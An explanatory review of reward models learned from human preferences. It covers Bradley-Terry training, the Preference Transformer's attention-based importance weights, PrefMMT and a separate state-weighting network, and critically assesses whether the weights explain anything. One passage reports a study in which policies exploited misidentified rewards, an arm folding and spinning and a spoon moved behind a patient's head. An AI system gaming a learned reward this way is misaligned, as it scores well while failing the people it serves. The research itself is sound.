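# Attention-Based Importance Weights as Explanations of Reward Functions Learned from Human Preferences

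## What is a reward model learned from preferences, and what would it mean to explain one?

A reward model is a learned function that assigns a number, the reward, to what an agent does at each time step. Researchers often train one on people's judgements of which of two short clips of the agent's behaviour is better. Some of these models also compute an importance weight for each time step, which sets how much that step counts towards its clip's score. Researchers have interpreted the steps with large weights as critical events, the moments that decided the person's choice. Whether that interpretation is correct depends on how the model computes its weights and on whether the reader wants to explain the model, the person or the task.

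### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called its policy, and it learns by adjusting the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards.

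Writing a reward function is easy for a video game with a score but hard for a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, use those two chores as examples where a simple reward computed from the robot's sensors often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. They instead learned the reward from human comparisons, because a person who cannot write down a formula for a good backflip can usually tell which of two attempts is better.

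Their system runs three processes at once. In the first, the agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves its policy using the rewards the reward model currently predicts. In the second, the system takes pairs of one- to two-second segments from the agent's behaviour and shows them as video to a human judge, who picks the better one, declares a tie or declines to compare them. The third fits the reward model, a neural network, to all the judgements collected so far. With 700 human labels per task, agents in eight simulated robotics tasks performed nearly as well as agents trained on the hand-written reward. A simulated hopping robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no hand-written reward, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

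In later work, the judge can be a program instead of a person. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses a vision-language model, a network that takes in both images and text, to label the pairs. Benchmark studies often use a scripted teacher, a program that looks up the task's hand-written reward (the ground-truth reward) and picks the segment with the larger total. The agent can also learn offline, without acting, as *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes. In this version, the judge compares segments from a fixed dataset, the reward model assigns a reward to every step in that dataset, and a standard algorithm learns a policy from the dataset with these rewards.

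### The Bradley-Terry model

The judge supplies choices and the network puts out numbers, so training needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write a segment of $H$ steps as $\sigma = ((s_1,a_1),\dots,(s_H,a_H))$, with states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$, and let $\hat r(s_t,a_t)$ be the step reward, the number the reward model gives to step $t$. The segment score is the sum

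$$S(\sigma)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\hat r(s_t,a_t),$$

and the probability that the judge prefers segment $\sigma^1$ to segment $\sigma^0$ is

$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^0)=\frac{e^{S(\sigma^1)}}{e^{S(\sigma^1)}+e^{S(\sigma^0)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(S(\sigma^1)-S(\sigma^0))}}.$$

Only the difference between the two scores matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the labelled pairs,

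$$L=-\big[\,y\log P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^0)+(1-y)\log P(\sigma^0\succ\sigma^1)\,\big],$$

where the label $y$ is 1 if the judge chose $\sigma^1$, 0 if the judge chose $\sigma^0$, and 0.5 for a tie. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the choice the judge made.

For example, a reward model might give the four steps of segment A the rewards 0.2, 0.1, 1.5 and 0.2, which add up to 2.0, and the four steps of segment B the rewards 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to 1.0. The predicted probability that the judge prefers A is then $e^{2}/(e^{2}+e^{1})=7.39/10.11\approx 0.73$. The loss on this pair is $-\ln 0.73\approx 0.31$ if the judge chooses A and $-\ln 0.27\approx 1.31$ if the judge chooses B. A model that gave even odds on every pair would have a loss of 0.69 on each.

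### One label for many steps

Suppose instead that each of the four steps in segment A has a reward of 0.5. The total is still 2.0, so the probability and the loss do not change. Rewards of −3, 0, 0 and 5 also give the same total. In the first version, most of the reward comes from the third step. In the second, every step contributes equally, and in the third, a large penalty on the first step is offset by a larger reward on the last. This one comparison cannot distinguish between the three versions.

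The derivative of the loss shows the same thing. For the reward at each step of the preferred segment, it is $-(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the judge's choice. In the example it is −0.27 at all four steps, so the label alone pushes all four rewards up equally, including the reward for any step where the agent blundered. Only other comparisons can distinguish the steps. If the blunder also appears in segments that lose, its reward will fall, and with enough varied pairs, the sums determine much about the individual rewards. But human labels are expensive, and experiments often use only a few hundred.

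This is a problem of credit assignment, which means working out which steps were responsible for a result given for the whole sequence. The term goes back to Marvin Minsky in 1961, and in reinforcement learning the result is usually an outcome. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes credit assignment as learning how much an action influenced an outcome, such as a win, that may come much later. In preference learning the result is a judgement, and the judge may have had reasons that have little to do with the outcome.

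Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plotted the step rewards that a standard reward model learns when a simulated robot arm has to close a box. The learned rewards were almost flat along each segment, while the ground-truth reward rose and fell. They argue that the loss stops separating two segments once the preferred one is ahead. This slightly overstates the effect, since the factor $1-P$ only shrinks (0.27 at a lead of 1, 0.02 at a lead of 4), but it is broadly right because a small advantage spread over all the steps is enough to fit the labels. The plot covers only example segments from one task, so it doesn't show how common flat rewards are.

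Shorter segments would narrow the problem, but Christiano and colleagues found that single frames needed far more comparisons to reach the same result. They also found that longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame. A longer clip gives a person more context for understanding it, but it also spreads the one label over more steps.

Preferences between segments of equal length also don't determine the level of the step rewards. Adding the same constant to every step reward raises both segments' totals by the same amount, so the difference between them does not change. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can change which policy is best. In a task where every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, raising each step reward to +1 leaves all the predicted preferences intact, but the best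 policy is now to stay away from the goal forever. A reader who wants to interpret step rewards therefore has to compare them with each other, because the level of a single step reward means nothing by itself.

### Two standard assumptions

The summed score has two assumptions built into it, which Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, spell out and reject.

One is that the reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. A reward that depends on what happened earlier is non-Markovian. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, give a simple case: an agent earns a reward in a treasure zone only if it first picked up a key somewhere else, and the recorded state contains nothing except the agent's position. The same position then deserves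 a reward on one visit and nothing on another. They handle this with a hidden state $h$ that accumulates along the segment,

$$S(\sigma)=\sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1}),\qquad h_{t+1}=\delta(h_t,s_t,a_t),$$

where $\delta$ is a learned update rule. The hidden state can stand for a fact about the world that the state description leaves out, such as the key. It can also stand for something in the judge, whose reaction to one moment of a video may depend on the moments before it. Strict Markovian rewards were never quite universal, and even Christiano and colleagues let their reward model for Atari games look at the last four frames.

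The other assumption is that every step reward counts equally in the sum, wherever it falls in the segment. Current methods still make this assumption; *UBP2* (2026), for instance, scores a segment by the plain sum of Markovian step rewards. The alternative is a weighted sum, $S(\sigma)=\sum_t w_t\hat r_t$, in which $w_t$ is the importance weight of step $t$. Kim and colleagues' Preference Transformer drops both assumptions and gets its weights from an attention layer.

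### Attention

Attention is a neural network operation that takes a weighted average of a list of vectors, with weights computed from the data. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) made it the main component of the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. In self-attention, the most common form, learned linear maps turn each position in a sequence into a query, a key and a value. The network matches queries with keys to compute the weights, and averages only the values.

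For a given query $q$, the network takes the dot product with every key $k_t$, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. It divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the vectors. A softmax then turns the results into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the average of the values $v_t$ under those weights:

$$\alpha_t=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_t/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{t'}\exp(q\cdot k_{t'}/\sqrt{d_k})},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_t\alpha_t v_t.$$

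If three positions have scaled matches of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The matches are scaled down by division because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. Without the division, the softmax would often put nearly all the weight on one position, and training makes little progress when that happens. A network can block a query from matching later positions by setting those matches to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Attention with this block is called causal, and attention without it is called bidirectional.

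When the sequence is a segment of behaviour, each position can be a time step, and if the values are step rewards, the output is a weighted average of rewards. The weights are proportions in that average, and how far they account for the final score depends on the values they multiply and on the rest of the network. People take the weights for an explanation because they are positive and sum to one, which makes them look like shares of responsibility. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention might make models more interpretable, citing some examples they had inspected.

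### The model, the judge and the task

A clip of 100 time steps might show a simulated four-legged robot walking through a maze. The robot turns right, towards the goal, at step 20, plants a leg badly against a wall at step 55, and flips onto its back at step 70. If the judge prefers the other clip of the pair, which step was the critical one?

Someone who asks about the model wants to know which steps affected its output. Because this is a fact about the model's computation, one can investigate it without the judge or the maze, by altering steps of the segment and computing the score again. Suppose the model has learned from its few hundred labels mainly to reward facing the goal. Then the turn at step 20 changes the score most, and the flip changes it little. An explanation that reports this is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model computes, even if it looks odd to a person.

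The judge may have rejected the clip because the robot ended up on its back, in which case the answer is step 70. Finding out requires studying the judge, for example by asking for reasons or showing edited clips.

Step 55 decided whether the robot would succeed at the task. With a better foothold, it would have walked on to the goal, but by step 70 it was already tipping over and no action could have saved it. Pignatelli and colleagues describe an extreme case, a small decision problem in which the first action alone determines the outcome. To find which step decided success at the task, one reruns the environment with different actions.

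Kim and colleagues published plots of importance weights from a maze task much like this one. The weights spike where the robot turns right to reach the goal in a successful segment, and where it flips over in a failed one. Most viewers would pick out the same moments, which makes the plots persuasive but also makes it hard to tell whether they are evidence about the model, the judge or the task.

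The three can differ in practice. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons for a robot arm that has to reach a target. The model ranked 96.6% of new test pairs correctly. A policy trained on it reached the target only 10% of the time, compared with 82.7% for a policy trained on the true reward, because the arm had learned to fold up and spin. In a second task, feeding a patient with a spoon, the model had learned the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance, so moving the spoon behind the patient's head scored better than feeding the patient. The labels in these experiments came from the true reward, so quirks of human judgment cannot explain the failures. The model's rewards depended on different things from those that mattered for the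 task, and accuracy on held-out pairs did not reveal this.

A reward model can differ from the judge in a way that no weight over time steps would expose. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge who wants a robot to pick up a box big enough for toys. In every training pair the large box is red and the small one blue, so a model that scores boxes by colour fits the labels perfectly, and it may later score a small red box above a large blue one. Because size and colour are visible in the same frames, an importance weight could correctly single out the moment of the grasp without showing which of the two properties the model responded to.

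Judges may not add up rewards at all. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads for the wall but the clip ends before the crash, so the total reward is zero. In the other, the car escapes a crash with a scrape, so the total is negative. The first clip has the higher total, but Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would choose the second. They propose that judges respond to regret, the amount by which the actions in a clip fall short of the best available ones. On 1,812 preferences that 50 people gave in a simple delivery game, regret had a loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for even odds, so it predicted choices better but still left a lot unexplained. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, a 2023 paper on the same two models, examines what happens when people judge by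 regret but the training formula assumes a sum of rewards. The number the network then learns for each step is closer to a measure of how good the decision was, relative to the best one available, than to a reward for what happened.

The literature on methods for the task question deals mostly with agents. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain an agent's policy, a sequence of its interactions with the environment, or a single action. It does not include learned reward models as a target. StateMask, a method covered in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), trains a second network to choose time steps at which the agent acts at random, with as little effect on the final reward as possible. Steps where random actions do no harm count as non-critical. StateMask thus relies on changing the agent's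 behaviour and observing the outcome, whereas an attention layer inside a reward model learns only from the recorded segments and the judge's labels.

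## How does the Preference Transformer compute a weight for each time step?

The Preference Transformer scores a segment by the weighted sum $\sum_t w_t\hat r_t$, and one network computes both the rewards and the weights. Kim and colleagues let the step reward $\hat r_t$ depend on every state and action from step 1 to step $t$, and the importance weight $w_t$ on the whole segment, including what happens after step $t$. To justify the weights, they cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman for the claim that people are highly sensitive to remarkable moments. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which video game players needed more time and more eye movements at states that could lead to a large reward or penalty.

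### From a segment to step rewards

The segments in the experiments are 100 steps long, about three seconds of video. The network turns each state and each action into an embedding, a vector of 256 numbers, using a learned linear map and a normalisation, so a segment becomes 200 vectors. The network then adds a learned position vector to each one to mark its time step. The state and action of the same step share one position vector.

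These vectors then pass through a causal transformer with the same design as the GPT language models but much smaller, with a single layer of four parallel attention operations. The causal mask blocks later positions, so the output for step $t$, a vector $x_t$, can contain information only about steps 1 to $t$. In the maze clip described earlier, $x_{70}$ could encode both that the robot is flipping over and that it planted a leg badly at step 55.

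The last component, which Kim and colleagues call the preference attention layer, is the new one. Learned linear maps turn each $x_t$ into a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value. The value is a single number, rather than a vector as in an ordinary attention layer, and serves as the step reward $\hat r_t$. Since $x_t$ contains only the past, the reward also depends only on the past.

### From attention to importance weights

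The preference attention layer matches every query with every key. It has no causal mask, so step 5 can attend to step 90 as easily as the reverse. For each step $i$, a softmax over the matches gives a row of attention values, and the output $z_i$ is the average of all the step rewards under that row:

$$\alpha_{i,t}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_t)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(q_i\cdot k_{t'})},\qquad z_i=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\alpha_{i,t}\,\hat r_t.$$

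(The published formula omits the usual division by $\sqrt{d_k}$.) There are now $H$ outputs, each a differently weighted average of the same $H$ rewards. The segment score is their mean, and swapping the order of the two sums shows where the importance weights come from:

$$S(\sigma)=\frac1H\sum_{i=1}^{H}z_i=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big(\frac1H\sum_{i=1}^{H}\alpha_{i,t}\Big)\hat r_t,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w_t=\frac1H\sum_{i=1}^{H}\alpha_{i,t}.$$

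In a table of attention values with one row per query and one column per key, $w_t$ is the average of column $t$. It measures how much attention step $t$ receives from all the steps in the segment, including itself.

Softmax values are positive, so the weights can't be negative. Each row adds up to one, so the $H$ rows together add up to $H$, and dividing by $H$ gives $\sum_t w_t=1$. The segment score is therefore a weighted average of the step rewards, so it lies between the smallest and largest of them.

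A segment of three steps is small enough to work by hand. Suppose the attention table is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.8&0.1\\0.2&0.7&0.1\\0.3&0.6&0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

and the step rewards are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The column averages give importance weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The score is $0.2\times0.1+0.7\times0.5+0.1\times0.9=0.02+0.35+0.09=0.46$. Going by rows gives the same answer, because the three outputs are 0.50, 0.46 and 0.42, and their mean is 0.46. If the other segment in the pair has a score of 0.06, the predicted probability that the judge prefers this one is $1/(1+e^{-0.40})\approx0.60$.

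The third step has the largest reward but adds only 0.09 to the score, while the second adds 0.35. Neither the weights alone nor the rewards alone show how much each step contributes to the total of 0.46.

Kim and colleagues present their formula as a generalisation of the standard one. The two are the same when every weight equals 1 and every reward depends only on the current step. Their attention layer can't produce that case because its weights must add up to one. The closest it can get is a weight of $1/H$ on every step, which turns the sum into a mean. For segments of equal length, this changes only the scale of the rewards, but by a large factor. With 100 steps, an advantage of 0.01 per step gives a lead of 1 under plain sums, while a weighted average needs reward differences of about 1 to produce the same lead.

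### How training sets the weights

A cross-entropy loss on the judge's choices trains both the rewards and the weights, so the network learns whatever weights help it fit those choices.

With a plain sum, one label pushes every step reward in the preferred segment up by the same amount. With importance weights, the derivative of the loss gives a push of $(1-P)\,w_t$ on the reward at step $t$. If the judge prefers the three-step segment above, $1-P$ is about 0.40 and the pushes on its three rewards are 0.08, 0.28 and 0.04. A step with a weight near zero gets almost no correction from the label, whatever its reward.

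The label also moves the attention itself. Raising the match between query $i$ and key $t$ changes the score at the rate

$$\frac1H\,\alpha_{i,t}\,(\hat r_t-z_i),$$

which is positive when the reward at step $t$ is above the row's current average and negative when it is below. In the first row of the example, the average is 0.50. If the judge prefers this segment, training moves attention away from the first step, with its reward of 0.1, and towards the third, with its reward of 0.9. If the judge rejects the segment, the movement is reversed. Weight therefore tends to gather on high-reward steps in segments that win and on low-reward steps in segments that lose. The same parameters have to serve every segment, so these are pressures during training and not a rule that the finished weights must obey.

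Training takes 10,000 gradient steps. With 1,000 labelled pairs from a maze task, it took less than ten minutes on one graphics card. Kim and colleagues mention that more layers and longer training can improve the results, but they kept the small model for speed.

### The policy learns without the weights

Kim and colleagues compute the reward for step $t$ of the policy's training dataset by feeding the network the 100 most recent steps, ending at $t$, and taking the last value in the preference attention layer, $\hat r_t$. They discard the queries, keys and weights. A step's reward can differ from the one it had in a labelled segment because it may have had less history there. For example, the tenth step of a segment has only nine steps before it.

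The policy therefore maximises a different quantity from the one trained on the judge's choices. In the three-step example, the third step contributed 0.09 to the segment's total of 0.46, but a policy learning from these rewards would receive the full reward of 0.9 for reaching it, nearly twice what it would get for the second step. Kim and colleagues leave using the weights in policy learning to future work. They suggest that the weights could help choose more informative pairs for labelling or stabilise the reinforcement learning algorithm.

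The policy chooses actions from the current state alone, even though its reward may depend on the preceding 100 steps. Kim and colleagues tried adding the previous step's predicted reward to the policy's input to give it some information about the history. With this input, the average score fell from 49.4 to 37.8 in the maze tasks and from 83.7 to 76.9 in locomotion. They suspect that the algorithm's settings, which other researchers had tuned for policies without any history, caused the drop.

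### Results with human labels

Kim and colleagues judged pairs of clips themselves, choosing the better clip or declaring a tie according to written criteria for each task. In the maze, for example, the robot should reach the goal as soon as possible without wandering or falling, and they ranked a fallen robot lower even if it was nearer the goal. They labelled 100 pairs for each medium-sized maze dataset, 1,000 for each large one, and 100 or 500 for each of the other datasets. They argue that control tasks need expert judges and leave tests with crowd workers to others.

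The tasks come in three groups. In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze. In the locomotion tasks, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d must move forward. In Robosuite, a robot arm lifts a cube or moves a can into a bin. All the policies learned offline with the same algorithm, Implicit Q-Learning (IQL). The numbers below are averages over four datasets per group and eight runs per dataset. For AntMaze and locomotion, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. For Robosuite, the number is the success rate in percent.

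| Tasks | Benchmark's own reward | Equal weights, no history | Equal weights, with history | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Locomotion | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robosuite | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

Both baselines add up step rewards with equal weights. One is a small ordinary network that takes only the current state and action. The other, which also uses history, is an LSTM (an older type of sequence network) that Kim and colleagues adapted from the work of Early and colleagues.

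The AntMaze margin is large. The locomotion margin is narrower than it looks, because about six-sevenths of the gap to the model without history comes from one dataset, on which that model scored 11.6 with a standard deviation of 30 across runs. On the two Walker2d datasets, the two models scored about the same.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the importance weights. Besides having these weights, the Preference Transformer uses a different type of network from the LSTM and, unlike the other baseline, has access to history. The obvious control is the same causal transformer with equal weights, but the paper doesn't report that experiment in the main text or the appendices.

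An appendix offers indirect evidence. Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with labels from a scripted teacher that counts every step equally. If the Preference Transformer's advantage in AntMaze came from capturing the moments that people find striking, it should shrink with these labels. It stayed large, with average scores of about 50 for the Preference Transformer, 39 for the LSTM and 26 for the equal-weight model without history. Kim and colleagues think that access to history gives the rewards a better shape. The weights might still help training in some other way, but they can't have helped here by capturing human emphasis, because the labels contained none.

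With 300 human comparisons, a Hopper robot learned to do double backflips using the Preference Transformer but not using the Markovian reward model. A reward for a double backflip has to depend on how many rotations the robot has already made, which the current state doesn't record.

### Other teams' comparisons

Later studies reran the comparison and found a smaller or less consistent advantage for the Preference Transformer. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, used Kim and colleagues' human labels to train an equal-weight Markovian model. They tuned the model carefully and also trained it on random sub-sections of the labelled segments. This model beat the Preference Transformer's published score on five of eight locomotion and Robosuite datasets, which suggests that the original baseline was weak. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement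 Learning* (2024) reports new implementations of both models on the four locomotion datasets, and each model scored higher on two. It also warns that details such as the normalisation of learned rewards can change the scores significantly.

The evidence for AntMaze is conflicting. In *PrefMMT*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) used 100 of the original human labels per dataset and again found a wide gap. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) describes a new set of labels from about 100 crowd workers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning. An equal-weight model and a transformer based on Kim and colleagues' design performed about equally well when trained on those labels. The table gives average scores with IQL, the algorithm used in the original experiments.

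| Tasks | Comparison | Equal weights, no history | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | Zhao and colleagues | 17.3 | 41.1 |
| AntMaze | *Uni-RLHF* | 55.9 | 56.1 |
| Locomotion | Zhao and colleagues | 69.5 | 83.0 |
| Locomotion | *Hindsight Preference Learning* | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Locomotion | Hejna and Sadigh | 87.8 | 83.7 (original score) |
| Locomotion | *Uni-RLHF* | 73.3 | 69.1 |

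The *Uni-RLHF* averages cover more datasets than the others, so one should compare numbers within a row. The policy-learning algorithm also matters. With Conservative Q-Learning instead of IQL, the transformer in *Uni-RLHF* led on AntMaze by 50.1 to 37.1. This advantage might come from capturing key events, as the paper suggests, but these experiments also changed the network and the weights together.

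It is also hard to infer anything about the weights from policy scores, because a policy can do well on step rewards that look quite unlike the benchmark's. In *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) measured the correlation between the Preference Transformer's step rewards and the benchmark's across whole datasets. It was 0.34 and 0.50 on the two Walker2d datasets, but 0.04 and −0.09 on the two Hopper datasets. On the Hopper dataset with the negative correlation, the policy trained on the learned rewards averaged 89.6, compared with 80.8 for a policy trained on the benchmark's own reward, though both varied a great deal between runs. Rajaram and colleagues left AntMaze out of their tests because of a "critical bug" that An and colleagues had noted in 2023, which is another reason to be careful with the Preference Transformer's results on AntMaze, where its lead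 was largest.

### The weight curves

Two plots provide the direct evidence that the weights are high at critical events. Each shows the step reward and the importance weight over one segment from the same large AntMaze dataset. The weight spikes at the right turn and the flip described earlier. In the successful segment, the reward climbs as the robot approaches the goal. In the failed segment, it stays low while the robot struggles in a corner and drops when the robot flips over. Kim and colleagues note that the two curves follow different trends, so the weight is not just a copy of the reward.

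If the weights over 100 steps were equal, each would be 0.01. A spike in such a plot means that a step has several times its equal share, which can still be a small part of the total. For example, ten steps with a weight of 0.03 each would stand out clearly but leave 70% of the weight on the other ninety.

In the paper, the claim about critical events rests on two segments from a dataset with 1,000 labelled pairs. Kim and colleagues show a successful and a failed segment as videos on their project page, with a coloured rim that brightens as the weight rises, and the supplementary material has more videos. They describe the weights as "well-aligned with human intent". They don't say how they chose the segments, and they give no count of how often a spike fell on an event that someone had marked in advance. They trained eight reward models from different random starting points but don't report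 whether the spikes fell in the same places in all eight.

The flip is also an easy case. The judges had instructions to mark down a fallen robot, so a model that fits their labels probably responds to falls in some way. A spike in weight at the flip is consistent with those instructions, but a reader who knows them would find almost any response to the flip convincing.

### Separate attention for states and actions

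Zhao and colleagues built PrefMMT on the idea that people judge a robot partly by how its actions fit its situation, such as whether the force of a grip suits the object. Whereas the Preference Transformer feeds states and actions into one sequence, PrefMMT splits them into two and passes each through its own causal transformer, which produces one vector per step. A second stage uses cross-attention, in which the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from the other. Each state query produces a weighted average of the action vectors from current and past steps, and each action query does the same with the state vectors. After further processing, the network averages the two results to get one reward per step.

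The segment score in PrefMMT is the plain sum of these rewards. Zhao and colleagues argue that the sum isn't really an equal one, because the attention inside the network has already weighted each reward. This is a much looser sense of weighting than in the Preference Transformer, where $w_t$ multiplies a finished step reward and one can compute exactly how much each step adds to the score. Attention in PrefMMT mixes vectors before any reward exists, so no single number measures how much a step counts.

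PrefMMT nonetheless scored higher than the Preference Transformer on average, with 56.4 against 41.1 on AntMaze and 88.3 against 83.0 on locomotion, so explicit importance weights are not necessary for good results. Zhao and colleagues also tested PrefMMT without the cross-attention stage, which leaves two causal transformers and a plain sum. This is the closest these studies come to the missing control. This version averaged 37.8 on AntMaze, close to the Preference Transformer's 41.1 and far above the 17.3 of the equal-weight model without history. On locomotion it averaged 71.3, barely above the equal-weight model's 69.5. The AntMaze result suggests that most of the gain there comes from the transformer and its access to history, but the evidence is only suggestive because this network also differs from the Preference Transformer in keeping states and actions separate.

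Zhao and colleagues plot the attention for four trajectories, one success and one failure from each of two tasks, AntMaze and closing a window with a robot arm. In the successful maze run, attention among the states rises at step 23, when the robot changes direction towards the goal, and again at step 93, just before the last corner. In the failed run, attention among the actions jumps at step 53, when the robot flips over, and stays high until step 84 while it struggles on the ground. These are much the same events as in the Preference Transformer's plots, which came from the same dataset.

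Each attention operation produces a table of values, and PrefMMT has three layers with four operations each. Zhao and colleagues don't explain how they reduced these tables to one curve. A curve can also match events only loosely. In the failed attempt at the window task, the cross-attention rises from step 0 to step 32 as the arm reaches for the handle, then rises further as the arm swings aimlessly. Zhao and colleagues count both stretches as meaningful, and together they cover the whole trajectory.

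## Can a separate weighting network pick out the states that explain a reward function?

The Preference Transformer's weights came out of an attempt to predict people's choices better. Zhang and Kashima (2023), in *Learning state importance for preference-based reinforcement learning*, wanted weights mainly to explain the reward function. Understanding a learned reward requires looking at what it does on example states, perhaps with a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that affect a network's output. But somebody has to choose those states, and most states in a long recording have little to do with the task. In a maze, a random state is likely to lie on the way to a dead end, and an explanation of its reward won't reveal much about how the model treats the goal.

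Zhang and Kashima assume that only a few states in a long sequence are critical to a preference. Their model therefore learns a weight for each state together with the reward, and the states with the largest weights become the examples that explain the reward function.

### A weight inside the step reward

The model has three learned parts. The encoder is a network that turns a state $s$ into a vector $e(s)$. The weighting network takes that vector and produces a single number $w(s)$, the importance weight. The reward vector $\theta$ has the same length as $e(s)$ and is the same for every state. To score a segment, the model multiplies each encoded state by its weight, adds up the results and takes the dot product with $\theta$:

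$$S(\sigma)=\theta\cdot\sum_t w(s_t)\,e(s_t)=\sum_t \hat r(s_t),\qquad \hat r(s)=w(s)\;\theta\cdot e(s).$$

The method does not use actions, although Zhang and Kashima note that adding them would be easy. The Bradley-Terry model then turns the scores into a probability, as usual.

Suppose the encoded states have two numbers each and $\theta=(2,-1)$. A segment of three states might look like this:

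| State | $e(s)$ | $\theta\cdot e(s)$ | Weight $w(s)$ | Step reward $\hat r(s)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| B | (0, 1) | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| C | (1, 2) | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

The segment score is 0.5. Each state adds its step reward to the score, so state C adds nothing even though it has the largest weight. Zhang and Kashima write that states with larger absolute weights matter more to the score, but this holds only among states with similar values of $\theta\cdot e(s)$.

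The separate network's weights, unlike softmax weights, can be negative and need not add up to one, so every state in a segment can have a large weight, or none can. Each weight depends only on the state, whereas in the Preference Transformer a step's weight also depends on the rest of the segment. A given state therefore has the same weight wherever it appears, so we can speak of important states in general. However, the weight can't reflect earlier events unless the state records them.

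This method has no queries or keys, although the official summary of Zhang's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Human Guidance*, calls it an attention mechanism. The weight is a factor in each step's reward, and the segment score is still a sum of Markovian rewards, as in the standard model. The policy learns from the full product $w(s)\,\theta\cdot e(s)$, whereas Kim and colleagues discard their weights before policy learning.

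The size of a weight has no meaning by itself. If one multiplies all the weights in the example by 10, to get 5, 5 and 9, and divides $\theta$ by 10, to get (0.2, −0.1), the rewards are still 1.0, −0.5 and 0. In general, for any constant $c$ other than zero,

$$\big(c\,w(s)\big)\,\Big(\frac{\theta}{c}\cdot e(s)\Big)=w(s)\,\theta\cdot e(s).$$

With $c=-1$ every weight changes sign and every reward stays the same, so a negative weight doesn't mean that a state is bad. A reader can only compare the sizes of weights within one trained model. The labels don't fully determine even these relative sizes, because the encoder could halve its vectors for one type of state while the weighting network doubled the weights for that type. The penalties and the course of training determine which of these equivalent versions the model learns.

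### Two penalties on the weights

Nothing in the formulas makes the weights pick out a few states. Zhang and Kashima add two penalties to the cross-entropy loss for this purpose:

$$L=L_{\text{ce}}+\lambda_1\,\overline{\sum_{t}|w(s_t)|}+\lambda_2\,\overline{\sum_{t}\big(w(s_t)-w(s_{t+1})\big)^2},$$

where the bars stand for averages over the labelled pairs, and each sum covers both segments of a pair. The first penalty makes every nonzero weight costly, so a state should keep a large weight only if that helps to fit the labels. The second makes sudden jumps costly. Zhang and Kashima include it because critical events usually last for several steps, as when an enemy ship approaches the player's.

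In preliminary experiments with both penalties at full strength from the start, nearly all the weights ended up close to zero. A new network's outputs start small, and Zhang and Kashima suspect that the penalties kept them small. So they raise $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ steadily during training. The model can first use all the states to fit the preferences, and then has to reduce the weights of the states it doesn't need as the penalties grow.

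The freedom to rescale, however, weakens the penalties. Dividing every weight by 10 and multiplying $\theta$ by 10 reduces the first penalty tenfold and the second a hundredfold without changing any reward. Since the loss includes no penalty on $\theta$, training can lower both penalties by shrinking all the weights together, without choosing between states. Zhang and Kashima report that at least half the weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1 on every dataset, and take this as confirmation that the first penalty works. But a weight of 0.1 is small only if others in the same model are much larger, so the range alone can't confirm it. A heatmap of the weights for one Atari game is better evidence, because it shows runs of neighbouring states with similar weights and clear differences between stretches of play.

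### Which states the weights picked out in BeamRider

The game was BeamRider, in which the player shoots down enemies from a spacecraft at the bottom of the screen. Zhang and Kashima took 750 segments of 60 steps from recorded play and formed 5,000 pairs. A program supplied three preference labels for each pair, drawing them at random using Bradley-Terry probabilities and the ground-truth reward. Zhang and Kashima also hid the score display from the reward model, which could otherwise have inferred the reward from it.

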